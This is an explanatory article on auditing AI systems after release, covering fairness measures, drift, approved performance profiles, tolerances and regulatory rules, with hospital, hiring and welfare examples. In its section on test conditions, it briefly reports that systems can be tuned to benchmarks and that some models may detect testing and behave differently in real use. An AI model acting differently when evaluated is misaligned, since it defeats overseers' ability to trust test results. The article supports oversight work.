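# Auditing AI Systems After Release: Independent Audits, Fairness Reviews by Group, and What to Do When Performance Drifts

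## What is checked after release, and against what

Auditing an AI system after release means checking whether it still performs as well as it did when it was approved. These systems include models that predict which patients will fall ill, tools that rank job applicants, software that helps officials decide claims for public benefits, and language models that an organisation rents from an outside company. Organisations usually approve such systems based on tests run before release. Patients, applicants and software all change afterwards, and performance can change with them, sometimes for one group of people while the average hardly moves. To detect this, an organisation needs a written record of the system's performance at approval and measures that a second person can recompute from the same data.

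### Who checks

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines the two parties closest to a system. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for private use. A company that sells a model to hospitals is a provider, and the hospitals that use it are deployers. A hospital that builds and uses its own model is both. Language models often involve more parties, because the company that sells a hospital a tool may have built it on another company's model.

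An auditor assesses the system against stated criteria and has not built it, run it or acquired a stake in the result. The regulator enforces the law. In the EU, this is a national "market surveillance authority". The people the system affects, such as patients, applicants and claimants, rarely chose it but bear the consequences of its errors.

These parties take part in checks of very different weight.

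| Activity | Who does it | How often | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Usually the deployer's own staff, sometimes the provider | Daily to monthly, as data arrive | Staff can raise an alert but seldom decide what follows |
| Fairness review | A standing group inside the deploying organisation, working from a set list of data | On a fixed schedule, for example every quarter | The group can order an investigation, a change or a pause |
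| Independent audit | An outsider with no part in the system and no stake in the result | At set intervals, often yearly, and after major changes | The auditor reports; managers, regulators or courts must act |

Monitoring tends to fall to the deployer because the deployer has the data on outcomes. For example, a hospital knows which patients came back, but the company that sold it the model learns this only if the hospital shares the data. The AI Act's term "post-market monitoring system" covers only what providers do.

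Monitoring can show that a tool misses more patients in one group than in another, but it cannot determine how large a difference the hospital should accept. A fairness review makes someone responsible for that judgement. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, a paper on clinical AI, lists among its unsolved problems whether and when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to pause a tool. Until somebody solves that problem, a named group of people has to decide case by case.

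The independent auditor has the most freedom to criticise but the least direct power. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes audits as producing information that other people then have to understand and use. Any force an audit has beyond that comes from outside, for example from a law. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires software that screens candidates for jobs or promotion to undergo a "bias audit", an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) bars employers from using such a tool if its last bias audit is more than a year old. It also bars people from auditing a tool if they helped to develop, distribute or use it, or if they work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

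### Unsettled terms

People often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" as synonyms, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties organisation. Whatever an exercise is called, Bogen suggests asking how specific its questions are and how independent the people asking them are. The two can vary separately, since a company's own staff can run a very precise test and an outsider can explore broadly with no fixed list of harms.

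Definitions of an audit differ most on whether it must be independent. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, describes an AI audit as an evaluation of performance or process against transparent criteria. NTIA grants that organisations can audit themselves, but it reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations. The 2026 textbook definition that Diakopoulos quotes does not require independence, although he would prefer to call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" or "assurance". Readers who see "audit" in a vendor's brochure should find out which sense the vendor means.

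*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, is the broadest recent attempt at a common vocabulary. It defines monitoring as any measurement, continuous or not, of a system that is at least partly in operation. This includes components that interact directly with the system but excludes wider matters such as economic trends or how many people adopt AI. Under this definition, an audit would also count as monitoring. One workshop participant asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?", and the report lists the question as open.

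Their method explains what kind of document this is. They began with 23 papers and a draft set of categories, for which they also took suggestions from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, two small ones with 33 federal staff and 26 outside experts, and a large one with 157 people from companies, universities and testing organisations. The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme. Six categories of monitoring came out of this, to which a hospital's readmission model can supply the examples:

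- Functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended. Do the flags still catch the patients who come back?
- Operational: whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure. Does the list of flags arrive every morning?
- Human factors: how people and the system interact, and whether its output is clear and of high quality. Do nurses read the flags or ignore them?
- Security: where the system is open to attack or misuse.
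- Compliance: whether it meets laws, standards and internal rules.
- Large-scale impacts: wide downstream effects, which the authors tie to "human flourishing".

The six categories describe practitioners' concerns. Rao and colleagues did not test any monitoring method, and they wrote mainly with generative AI in mind, though they consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning. None of the categories is about differences between groups, so a hospital could assign staff to all six and never work out how the model performs for any one group. The closest match is a participant's question, under large-scale impacts, about how to make sure that certain groups do not suffer adverse events disproportionately.

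### The approved profile

Every check after release needs something to compare with, and the approved profile provides it. This is the written record of the version, intended use, population and measured performance on which an organisation approved a system, along with the limits it must stay within. A tolerance is how far a measure may move from its value at launch before someone must act, and a floor is the lowest acceptable value, whatever the value at launch. Suppose a system launches with a score of 0.90, a tolerance of 0.05 and a floor of 0.75. A later reading of 0.83 is above the floor, but the score has fallen by 0.07, which exceeds the tolerance, so someone has to find out why. The floor is needed because performance can also decline gradually, with each re-approval setting a slightly lower launch value and no single drop large enough to breach the tolerance. Many organisations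 seem to have neither limit. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had established baselines at all, and pointed to the need for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. Bogen advises fixing the acceptable range before running the test, which makes it harder to adjust the range to fit the result.

### The measures

Most predictive systems give each person a probability and flag everyone at or above a chosen cut-off, called the decision threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard measures to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data covered 894 women, 434 with malignant tumours and 460 with benign ones. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the women with malignant tumours and missed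 20. It correctly left 296 of the women with benign tumours unflagged and wrongly flagged 164.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags:

414 / (414 + 20) = 0.95

Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged:

296 / (296 + 164) = 0.64

Lowering the model's threshold raises its sensitivity and lowers its specificity, so it catches more cancers but also sends more healthy women for major surgery. A model that flagged everyone would have a perfect sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0, so a sensitivity figure means little without the threshold and the specificity. Van Calster and colleagues also object to requirements such as "at least 90% sensitivity", because the threshold that meets them depends on the specificity and on how common the disease is. They would set the threshold by weighing the harm of a missed cancer against the harm of an unnecessary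 operation. A threshold of 10%, for instance, means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one on a malignant tumour.

That advice seems right for choosing a model. After release, the narrower task is to monitor a model whose threshold is already fixed, so a fall in sensitivity is a sign that the model, the data or the patients have changed, or that the month's result was due to chance. Sensitivity is also easy for a ward manager to picture because it reflects how many patients were missed.

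Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. The simplest check divides the number of observed cases by the number the model expected, which is the sum of all its predicted probabilities. For ADNEX that sum was about 353:

434 / 353 = 1.23

There were 23% more cancers than the model's probabilities implied, even though it caught 95% of them at the 10% threshold. A model can distinguish sick patients from healthy ones well and still give inaccurate probabilities of illness. Even a ratio of exactly 1 between observed and predicted cancers doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate, because risks that are too high for some patients can cancel out risks that are too low for others. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend plotting predicted against observed risk over the whole range.

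In hiring, the usual measures are simpler. The selection rate is the share of a group's members whom the tool selects. In the New York rule's own example, 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview:

40 / 100 = 0.40

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If that other group's rate were 0.50, the ratio for Hispanic women would be:

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

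An auditor can compute both figures on the day of the decision. To compute sensitivity, specificity and calibration, the auditor must wait for the label, which is the true outcome that a prediction is checked against. Because an impact ratio does not use the label, it cannot show whether the tool selected the right people. In a hospital, it can even mislead. A group with more readmissions should receive more follow-up calls, so an impact ratio of 1 might mean that the model is missing some of that group's patients.

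A fairness gap is the value of a performance measure in one group minus its value in another. With a sensitivity of 0.70 in one group and 0.80 in the other:

0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10

The ideal value is 0, but the choice of measure matters. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained a model to predict readmission within 30 days of surgery at hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In its first test, the sensitivity gap between women and men was −0.138 and the specificity gap was +0.114. The model missed a larger share of readmitted women than of readmitted men, but among patients who were not readmitted, it raised false alarms about a smaller share of women. Judged by specificity alone, the model would have seemed to work better for women. Davis and colleagues point out that part of such a gap can arise because using one threshold for everybody produces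 gaps on some measures whenever the outcome is more common in one group than in another. They mainly studied how the gaps changed over the following ten years. A change over time in a fairness gap is called fairness drift, while drift on its own means any change over time in a system's inputs, in how those inputs relate to outcomes, or in its performance.

### A hospital model

An invented example puts numbers on most of what an audit involves. A hospital discharges 2,000 patients a month. A model scores each patient and flags those at high risk of returning, and a nurse calls every flagged patient. Within 30 days, 200 of the 2,000 are back in hospital. At launch the model's sensitivity was 0.80, meaning it flagged 160 of those 200 patients and missed 40. Sensitivity was also 0.80 in every group the hospital lists in the approved profile. The floor for sensitivity is 0.75, overall and for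 each group.

A sensitivity of 0.80 is fairly good for this task. The Veterans Affairs model started with a sensitivity of 0.694 and a specificity of 0.678. At those rates, this hospital would catch 139 of the 200 returning patients among its 2,000 discharges, and would also phone about 580 people who were not going to return.

The launch figure comes from a period when the nurses were already making their calls. A call that works keeps the patient at home, and that patient then looks like a false alarm in the data. For example, a hospital might have 200 readmissions before any calls, 160 of them among patients the model would have flagged, which is a sensitivity of 0.80. If calls now prevent 40 of those 160, the hospital will count 120 flagged cases out of 160 readmissions, a sensitivity of 0.75, even though the model has not changed. Measuring at launch with the calls in place avoids comparing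 a figure from before the calls with one from after they began.

It does not show that the calls help patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) found that a prediction model can keep good discrimination or calibration after deployment and still harm the patients whose treatment it guides. To learn whether the calls help, the hospital would have to compare patients who received one with similar patients who did not.

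Group B, one of the groups in the profile, accounts for 30 of the 200 monthly cases. At launch, the model flagged 24 of those 30. If it misses two more in a later month, group B's sensitivity falls to 22 / 30 = 0.73, which is below the floor. The model would have to miss eleven more cases than at launch for sensitivity across all patients to fall below the floor.

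## Why tests before release do not settle later performance

A hospital's readmission model can miss more of group B's patients than it did a year earlier, even if the hospital has not changed the model. Several causes can produce the same fall in sensitivity, and to repair the model, the hospital has to know which one is responsible.

### Test conditions unlike real use

Some systems never perform as well in use as they did in testing, because the test was easier than the job. The Singapore Eye Research Institute developed an AI that grades diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can blind people with diabetes. It used photographs that hospital experts had taken with fixed cameras after widening the patients' pupils. In many poorer countries, screening depends on field workers with little training, who use handheld cameras and do not widen the pupils. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic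 Retinopathy Grading System* reports that the AI's sensitivity for eyes that needed a specialist was about 72% on field workers' photographs of 11,199 people in India. The US regulator's benchmark in the trials of another such system was 85%, according to *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*.

Equipment alone can affect an AI system's results. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's AI for reading mammograms on 115,973 women from five British screening services. The AI recommended recalling 6.3% of women for further tests on one manufacturer's older scanner and 10.9% on the same manufacturer's newer scanner. Most studies of such systems would have missed this difference because they use one site and one device from one vendor,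 as *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* points out. A hospital that replaces its scanners may be using a combination of AI and scanner that nobody has tested.

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a test captures only some of what users will see. Developers can also tune a system to a well-known benchmark. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) compares this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Rao and colleagues also cite evidence that some models can detect when they are being tested, so these models may behave differently in real use.

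### A changed population

Kelly and colleagues also ran the mammography AI at 12 sites in London in 2023, without letting it influence anyone's care. They had set its threshold using data from 2016. In about the first two weeks, the AI's recall rates at the two services involved were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After the team chose a stricter threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

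The model still ranked images as well as before. A common measure of this is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. It was 0.98 in both the older and newer data. But the scores had shifted relative to the threshold, perhaps because the women, the scanners, or both had changed. The AI was recommending recall for more than twice as many women as the human readers were, and an auditor who looked only at the AUC would have missed this.

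Populations can change abruptly or over many years. The pandemic altered the mix of patients so much that a sepsis model had to be switched off. Among the surgical patients whom Davis and colleagues followed at US veterans' hospitals, the share of women rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%.

A lower rate of readmission can change some measures and leave others alone. Suppose that returning patients look the same to the model as returning patients always did, and likewise for those who stay well, but that fewer patients return. Sensitivity depends only on the first set of patients and specificity only on the second, so neither changes. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, depends on both. With the veterans model's initial sensitivity of 0.694 and specificity of 0.678, it would be, at the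 2013 readmission rate:

(0.694 × 0.093) / (0.694 × 0.093 + 0.322 × 0.907) = 0.181

At the 2023 rate:

(0.694 × 0.073) / (0.694 × 0.073 + 0.322 × 0.927) = 0.145

If the rate fell like this in only one group, a fairness gap of −0.036 would open on this measure, but the gaps in sensitivity and specificity would not change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves more generally that when outcome rates change within groups in this way, some fairness measures can change for a fixed model and others cannot. A reviewer who tracks only the measures that can change may report fairness drift in a model that still detects the same share of each group's cases.

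### A changed relation between inputs and outcomes

The patients may also stay the same while their risks change. If a town starts a good home-care service, an 80-year-old who lives alone becomes less likely to return to hospital, but a model trained on earlier years gives the same score as before. The inputs don't show this change, so the hospital finds out only when the labels arrive and show fewer readmissions than the model predicted.

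*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) describes a simulated recession in which employment data became more useful for predicting loan outcomes. Across the test years, the gap between racial groups in how often the models gave a favourable result ranged from about 0.01 to 0.03, and the gap in sensitivity ranged from about 0.01 to 0.08. The gaps changed most during the recession. These changes are modest, and because the recession was simulated, they are weak evidence of how a real one would affect a lender's model.

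### Decisions that alter later data

The hospital's phone calls, which can lower its measured sensitivity, are one example. In other settings, a system's decisions can reinforce its mistakes. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (2026) simulates teaching software that chooses exercises based on its estimate of each pupil's ability. If the estimate is too low, the software assigns remedial work, so the pupil learns less and has little chance to show more ability. In the simulation, this held back one group of pupils more than another.

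The remedy was to give pupils a question that tested their ability whenever they had spent a long time on remedial work. This almost stopped the gap in final ability between the two groups from widening, leaving an increase of 0.003 on the simulation's scale. The software still underrated the disadvantaged group relative to the other, although the difference between the groups in estimation error shrank from −0.047 to −0.026. The simulation shows that such a loop is possible, but not how often it occurs in schools.

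A similar loop can occur in fraud detection. An agency learns whether an application was faulty mainly by investigating it. If a model selects which applications to investigate, the next model's training data will contain few of the cases the first one missed.

### Changes in how people use a system

Staff can alter a system's results without changing its software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares recall rates with and without AI in six studies. With AI, recall fell by 20% in a Danish programme and by 21% in a US practice, but rose by 13% in a Spanish programme. The review attributes the differences to where each programme set its threshold and how it settled disagreements between readers, rather than to the algorithm. This is plausible, but the programmes probably differed in other ways too, and none of the comparisons tracks a single clinic before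 and after it changed its routine. Still, a clinic that starts sending every disagreement to a senior radiologist cannot assume its recall rate will stay the same.

With language models, the range of uses is much wider. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of teachers who write lesson plans and programmers who write software with the same model. Average performance across all users will change if the mix of users changes, even if the model performs each task as well as before.

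### Updates, and ten years of surgical patients

Organisations update models to repair drift, but an update can also cause drift. The deployer may not have chosen the update, since providers can change a language model while customers are using it. The most detailed evidence on how updates affect different groups comes from Davis and colleagues, whose data covered 1,739,666 operations on about a million veterans.

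The team used 2013 data to build three random forests, models that combine the predictions of many decision trees. One predicted death within 30 days of surgery, another predicted unplanned readmission, and the third predicted pneumonia. The inputs followed those of a risk calculator that American surgeons already use, and did not include race or ethnicity. The team then measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, overall and by self-reported race and sex.

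They ran two versions of each model and left the first unchanged. In the second, software monitored calibration among all patients together and, when it worsened, selected the smallest correction that would help. These corrections adjusted the predicted probabilities without rebuilding the model. Over the ten years, the death model received two corrections, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six.

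| Outcome predicted | Model left alone | Model with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Accuracy and calibration declined. The gaps in accuracy and specificity between women and men widened. | Calibration steadied, but accuracy did not recover. The gaps between women and men grew less but did not return to their initial size. |
| Readmission | This model had the largest overall decline. The gaps between Black and White patients stayed stable, while those between women and men widened. | Accuracy and calibration returned to about their initial levels or better. The gaps in accuracy and specificity between women and men returned to near their initial size. Overall sensitivity fell below its initial value. |
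| Pneumonia | Accuracy and specificity fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. The gaps in both between women and men widened, but their gap in calibration narrowed. | Both racial groups gained, but the gap between them remained. The calibration gap between women and men stopped narrowing. |

The pneumonia model's calibration gap between men and women narrowed because calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women. Updating the model helped men more than women, and in later years the gap was larger than in the model left alone. A hospital that watched only the gap would have preferred the model without updates, even though it was less well calibrated for men. The model's accuracy gap between women and men widened. Davis and colleagues write in their discussion that updating reduced some of this gap, but their statistical test found no effect.

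Updating the readmission model restored its accuracy and calibration, but the updated model caught a smaller share of returning patients than the model had in 2013. As readmissions became rarer, the original model's probabilities were probably too high, so it flagged more patients, caught more of those who returned and raised more false alarms. Corrections that lowered the probabilities would reverse these effects. If our hospital judged an update by accuracy and calibration alone, it could approve one that took sensitivity below the floor of 0.75.

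Accuracy is the share of all patients whom a model classifies correctly. When only 2% of patients develop pneumonia, nearly all of those classified correctly are people who stayed well, so the pneumonia model's initial accuracy (0.808) was almost the same as its specificity (0.810). Gaps in accuracy therefore mostly reflect false alarms and reveal little about missed cases. All three models initially had higher accuracy and specificity for women, so a wider gap between the sexes meant relatively more false alarms for men.

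The study has several limits:

- Davis and colleagues could compare only Black with White patients and women with men, because other groups were too small to follow quarter by quarter. Even among the women, who made up 9% of cases, the initial estimates were imprecise.
- They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests. They used a strict significance level of 0.01 to compensate in part, and describe the work as exploratory.
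- They examined one type of model in one health system, and only updates aimed at the whole population. An update designed around particular groups might do better.
- They applied the models to past records, so no model's predictions affected a patient's care or the data that followed.

### A welfare model whose bias came back

Amsterdam let a model called Smart Check affect real people. The city began designing it in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation, which can involve demands for bank statements or home visits. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes the project. The city trained the model on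 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age.

For its main test of fairness, the city divided the number of people wrongly flagged in each group by the number of applicants in that group. It chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first model, which wrongly flagged 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch applicants:

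17.68 / 13.70 = 1.29

The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong more often about the Dutch (39.60%) than the non-Dutch (33.33%).

The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among applicants who had not deserved investigation. On the test data, the shares of people wrongly flagged became almost equal between the two groups. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, reported that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

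In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. The first model's errors had affected men and non-Dutch applicants more, but in the pilot women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. According to the journalists, the pilot also led to more investigations, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The responsible alderman stopped the project in November 2023, after the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy. The city went back to using its caseworkers, although its earlier analysis had found that their errors affected women and Dutch nationals more.

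The city's account is milder. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model. The joint article describes them doing so, whereas Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced their screening. If it did, the city could only have compared the pilot with different applicants from an earlier period.

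Chance may explain part of the dispute about bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, roughly the first model's rate. A 22% difference would then mean about 132 women and 108 men were wrongly flagged, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. At a rate of 25%, the counts would be about 220 and 180, and the probability would be about 2%. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the pilot flagged too many people, which makes the higher rate more plausible. However, a comparison of several pairs of groups is likely to turn up one large difference by chance.

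A likelier explanation for the excess of flags is that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. A higher threshold could have corrected for this difference, but the difference would not explain why the bias changed direction. Lighthouse Reports found it hard to tell what caused the deterioration. The labels relied on investigators' judgement, and the correction had equalised errors among one set of applicants, which did not guarantee equal errors among the next.

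Better testing before the pilot would have caught at least one problem that the city had not checked for. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting made this worse.

### When release tests come close to enough

Those who trust release tests can point to systems that stay stable for years. The best example is the system in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), another AI for diabetic eye disease, which had screened more than 600,000 patients. About once a quarter from 2019 to 2023, the team drew some 400 photographs at random and had specialists grade them. For severe disease, the system's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. These results were similar to those of earlier studies, though the studies differed somewhat in what they measured. The system graded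 four severe cases as milder than they were but still referred all four patients to a specialist.

It is reasonable to expect stable performance here because the system does one narrow task on one kind of image, and diabetes damages the retina in much the same way from year to year. Earlier tests also took place in India and used one of the same cameras. But the figures somewhat overstate performance because they cover only photographs on which all three graders agreed and exclude those too poor to grade. The system rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60, but only 14.9% from younger patients. The headline figures also pool more than four years of data, which could conceal a bad quarter.

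Even with this result, Brant and colleagues recommend that all makers of medical AI monitor and publish performance, and they warn that updates intended as improvements can make a system worse. Before they graded the samples, clinics would have had trouble telling a stable system from a deteriorating one. A good release test can justify lighter monitoring for a system like theirs, but someone still has to draw samples and grade them.

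Tests before release are better than any later check at keeping weak systems out. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, researchers in India tested several eye-screening AIs and found that sensitivity ranged from 59.7% to 97.74% and specificity from 14.25% to 96.01%. No monitoring plan would make the worst of these worth deploying. Testers can run every candidate on the same images without a mistake harming anyone, and they can use old records whose outcomes are already known. Kelly and colleagues had 39 months of follow-up for each woman in their main study, so they could count cancers that appeared long after the mammogram. A clinic that starts using the AI today would have to wait more than three years for the same information.

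It is unknown how many deployed systems are as stable as the Indian one. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) finds comparatively few independent evaluations of deployed systems in employment and welfare services, despite plenty of research on the subject. Some of the best-known studies used real administrative data but examined models that no agency had deployed.

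## Writing down the performance a system was approved for

When an AI system is approved, few organisations seem to plan how they will check it later. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI healthcare tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator. Only 9% of the tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

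### What goes into the profile

The approved profile starts with the intended use and the population, because a performance figure holds only for the task and the patients it came from. If a manager begins using readmission scores to decide who can go home early, the model's sensitivity of 0.80 doesn't show that this is safe. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a company has approval for software that helps primary-care clinicians assess skin lesions. To offer a version to patients, the company would need a new authorisation, because use by patients creates risks that the first authorisation did not cover.

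The profile should also identify the exact version of the model and its settings. A name such as "version 2.1" is not enough, because staff can change which patients the model flags without changing the model itself. They might move the decision threshold, edit the code that prepares the inputs, or fill in missing blood results differently. The profile should record all of these, along with a checksum, which is a short code computed from a file's contents that will change if anyone alters the file. An auditor can then confirm that the hospital is running the model it approved.

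Each measure needs its counts and uncertainty as well as its value. A count such as "960 of 1,200" lets a second person recompute the sensitivity and see how much of a later change could be chance. Each group's results need the same detail, and the numbers there are often small. Rebocho, Marques and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 documents in *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* and describe health datasets with too few people in some groups as common. A small group's figures still belong in the table, with the count beside them, because merging several small groups into "other" produces a more stable figure that doesn't describe any of them.

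People tend to leave out the data sources, which can matter as much as the model version. Suppose the hospital counts only patients who return to its own wards. If it later gains access to regional records, it will also find patients who went to another hospital, and measured sensitivity may change even though the model and the patients are the same. The profile should state where the labels came from, which months they cover and whom the hospital excluded.

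Finally, the profile names an owner with the authority to switch the system off and lists the changes staff may make without approval. Without that list, staff must either take every small repair to a committee or decide for themselves which changes need approval.

### A short profile for the hospital model

The hospital bases its profile on a six-month trial run with the nurses' calls in place. During the trial it discharged 12,000 patients, and 1,200 of them returned within 30 days.

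| Entry | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Choosing which discharged patients a nurse phones. Not for deciding when a patient goes home. |
| Population | Adults discharged home from medical and surgical wards |
| Version and settings | Version 2.1, with its checksum; input code of the same date; missing blood results replaced by the median |
| Decision threshold | Flag at a predicted risk of 10% or more |
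| Data sources | Six months of the hospital's own records; readmissions elsewhere not counted |
| Reading period | Every quarter, once the 30-day outcomes are complete |
| Owner | The deputy medical director, by name |
| Changes allowed | Yearly recalibration on the latest 12 months of data, if the new version stays within every limit. New inputs, wards or thresholds need approval. |

The second part of the profile lists the measurements and their limits. The 95% ranges in brackets show how far chance alone could plausibly have moved each figure.

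| Measure | Value at launch | Tolerance | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all patients | 960 / 1,200 = 0.80 (0.78 to 0.82) | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity, group A | 816 / 1,020 = 0.80 (0.78 to 0.82) | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity, group B | 144 / 180 = 0.80 (0.74 to 0.86) | None | 0.75 |
| Specificity, all patients | 7,560 / 10,800 = 0.70 (0.69 to 0.71) | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Observed / expected readmissions | 1,200 / 1,200 = 1.00 (0.95 to 1.05) | 0.10 either way | None |

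A full profile would also give specificity and calibration for each group. Group B's range comes from the usual formula for a proportion:

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 180) = 0.058

The lower end of the range, 0.74, is below the floor. So even with six months of data, the hospital cannot be sure that the model was good enough for group B on the day of approval. A full year of data would have narrowed the range to between 0.76 and 0.84. The hospital can wait for the full year of data, or it can approve the model now and record the doubt.

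### Setting tolerances and floors

Dolin and colleagues write the relative kind of limit as a formula. If M₀ is performance at launch, M₁ is performance now and τ is the tolerance, the model has degraded when:

M₀ − M₁ > τ

They leave τ to the user, who should set it at a drop that matters clinically. A relative limit is useful for detecting change, but any error in the launch figure carries over into it. If the trial measured sensitivity at 0.80 but the true value was 0.78, a later reading of 0.77 looks like a loss of 0.03 when the model has lost only 0.01. An absolute floor avoids this problem because it does not depend on the launch figure, but a very good system can lose much of its value before anyone has to act.

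FDA's hypothetical examples include both kinds. In one, a company may retrain software that warns intensive-care staff about unstable patients, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original version's. In another, a company may make a cancer-imaging system faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. FDA leaves the company to choose the margin and the level.

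The consequences of errors matter most in setting the floor, and a good place to start is what the hospital would do without the model. Suppose nurses used to choose whom to phone by their own judgement, and reached 70% of returning patients with about the same number of calls. A model with a sensitivity below 0.70 would then be worse than no model. The hospital sets its floor higher, at 0.75, because outcomes take 30 days to arrive and an investigation takes longer, and the model's performance may keep declining in the meantime. Group B has the same floor because a missed patient is harmed just as much in either group.

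The minimum specificity is based on the nurses' capacity of 800 calls a month. At a specificity of 0.65, the model would wrongly flag 630 of the 1,800 patients who stay well and correctly flag 160 who return, for a total of 790 calls.

The tolerance weighs the cost of investigating against the cost of doing nothing. Suppose that catching a returning patient is worth $1,000 on average, counting the calls that fail, and that an investigation costs $10,000 in staff time. With 600 returning patients in a quarter, the investigation pays for itself within one quarter if it reverses a drop of:

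10,000 / (600 × 1,000) = 0.017

But a tolerance of 0.017 would produce too many false alarms. Even if the model's true sensitivity stayed at exactly 0.80, the quarterly reading would fall more than 0.017 below that by chance in about one quarter in seven. With a tolerance of 0.03, a false alarm happens in about 3% of quarters, or 6% to 7% after allowing for chance in the launch figure too. The hospital accepts some undetected loss so that staff will take the alarms seriously. If it applied the 0.03 tolerance every month, with 200 cases instead of 600, it would have a false alarm in about one month in eight.

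Limits are less reliable for group B because it has few cases. With about 90 returning patients a quarter, its measured performance would fall below the floor about one quarter in eight even if the model had not changed. In a single month, with 30 cases, this would happen almost one time in four. A tolerance of 0.03 would cause even more false alarms, so the hospital gives group B only a floor. Accepting more false alarms is better here than lowering the floor enough to make them rare, which would let the model miss more of group B's patients than the hospital considers acceptable. The first response to an alarm can be simple, such as reading the records of the patients the model missed. Formal tests against both kinds of limit can distinguish chance from decline more carefully.

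### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices normally need a new authorisation before they make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for a maker that retrains its model every year. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without seeking a new authorisation.

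The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a final version issued in August 2025 that followed the final version of December 2024. Its recommendations keep the plan's three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the guidance also covers which changes still need a new submission.

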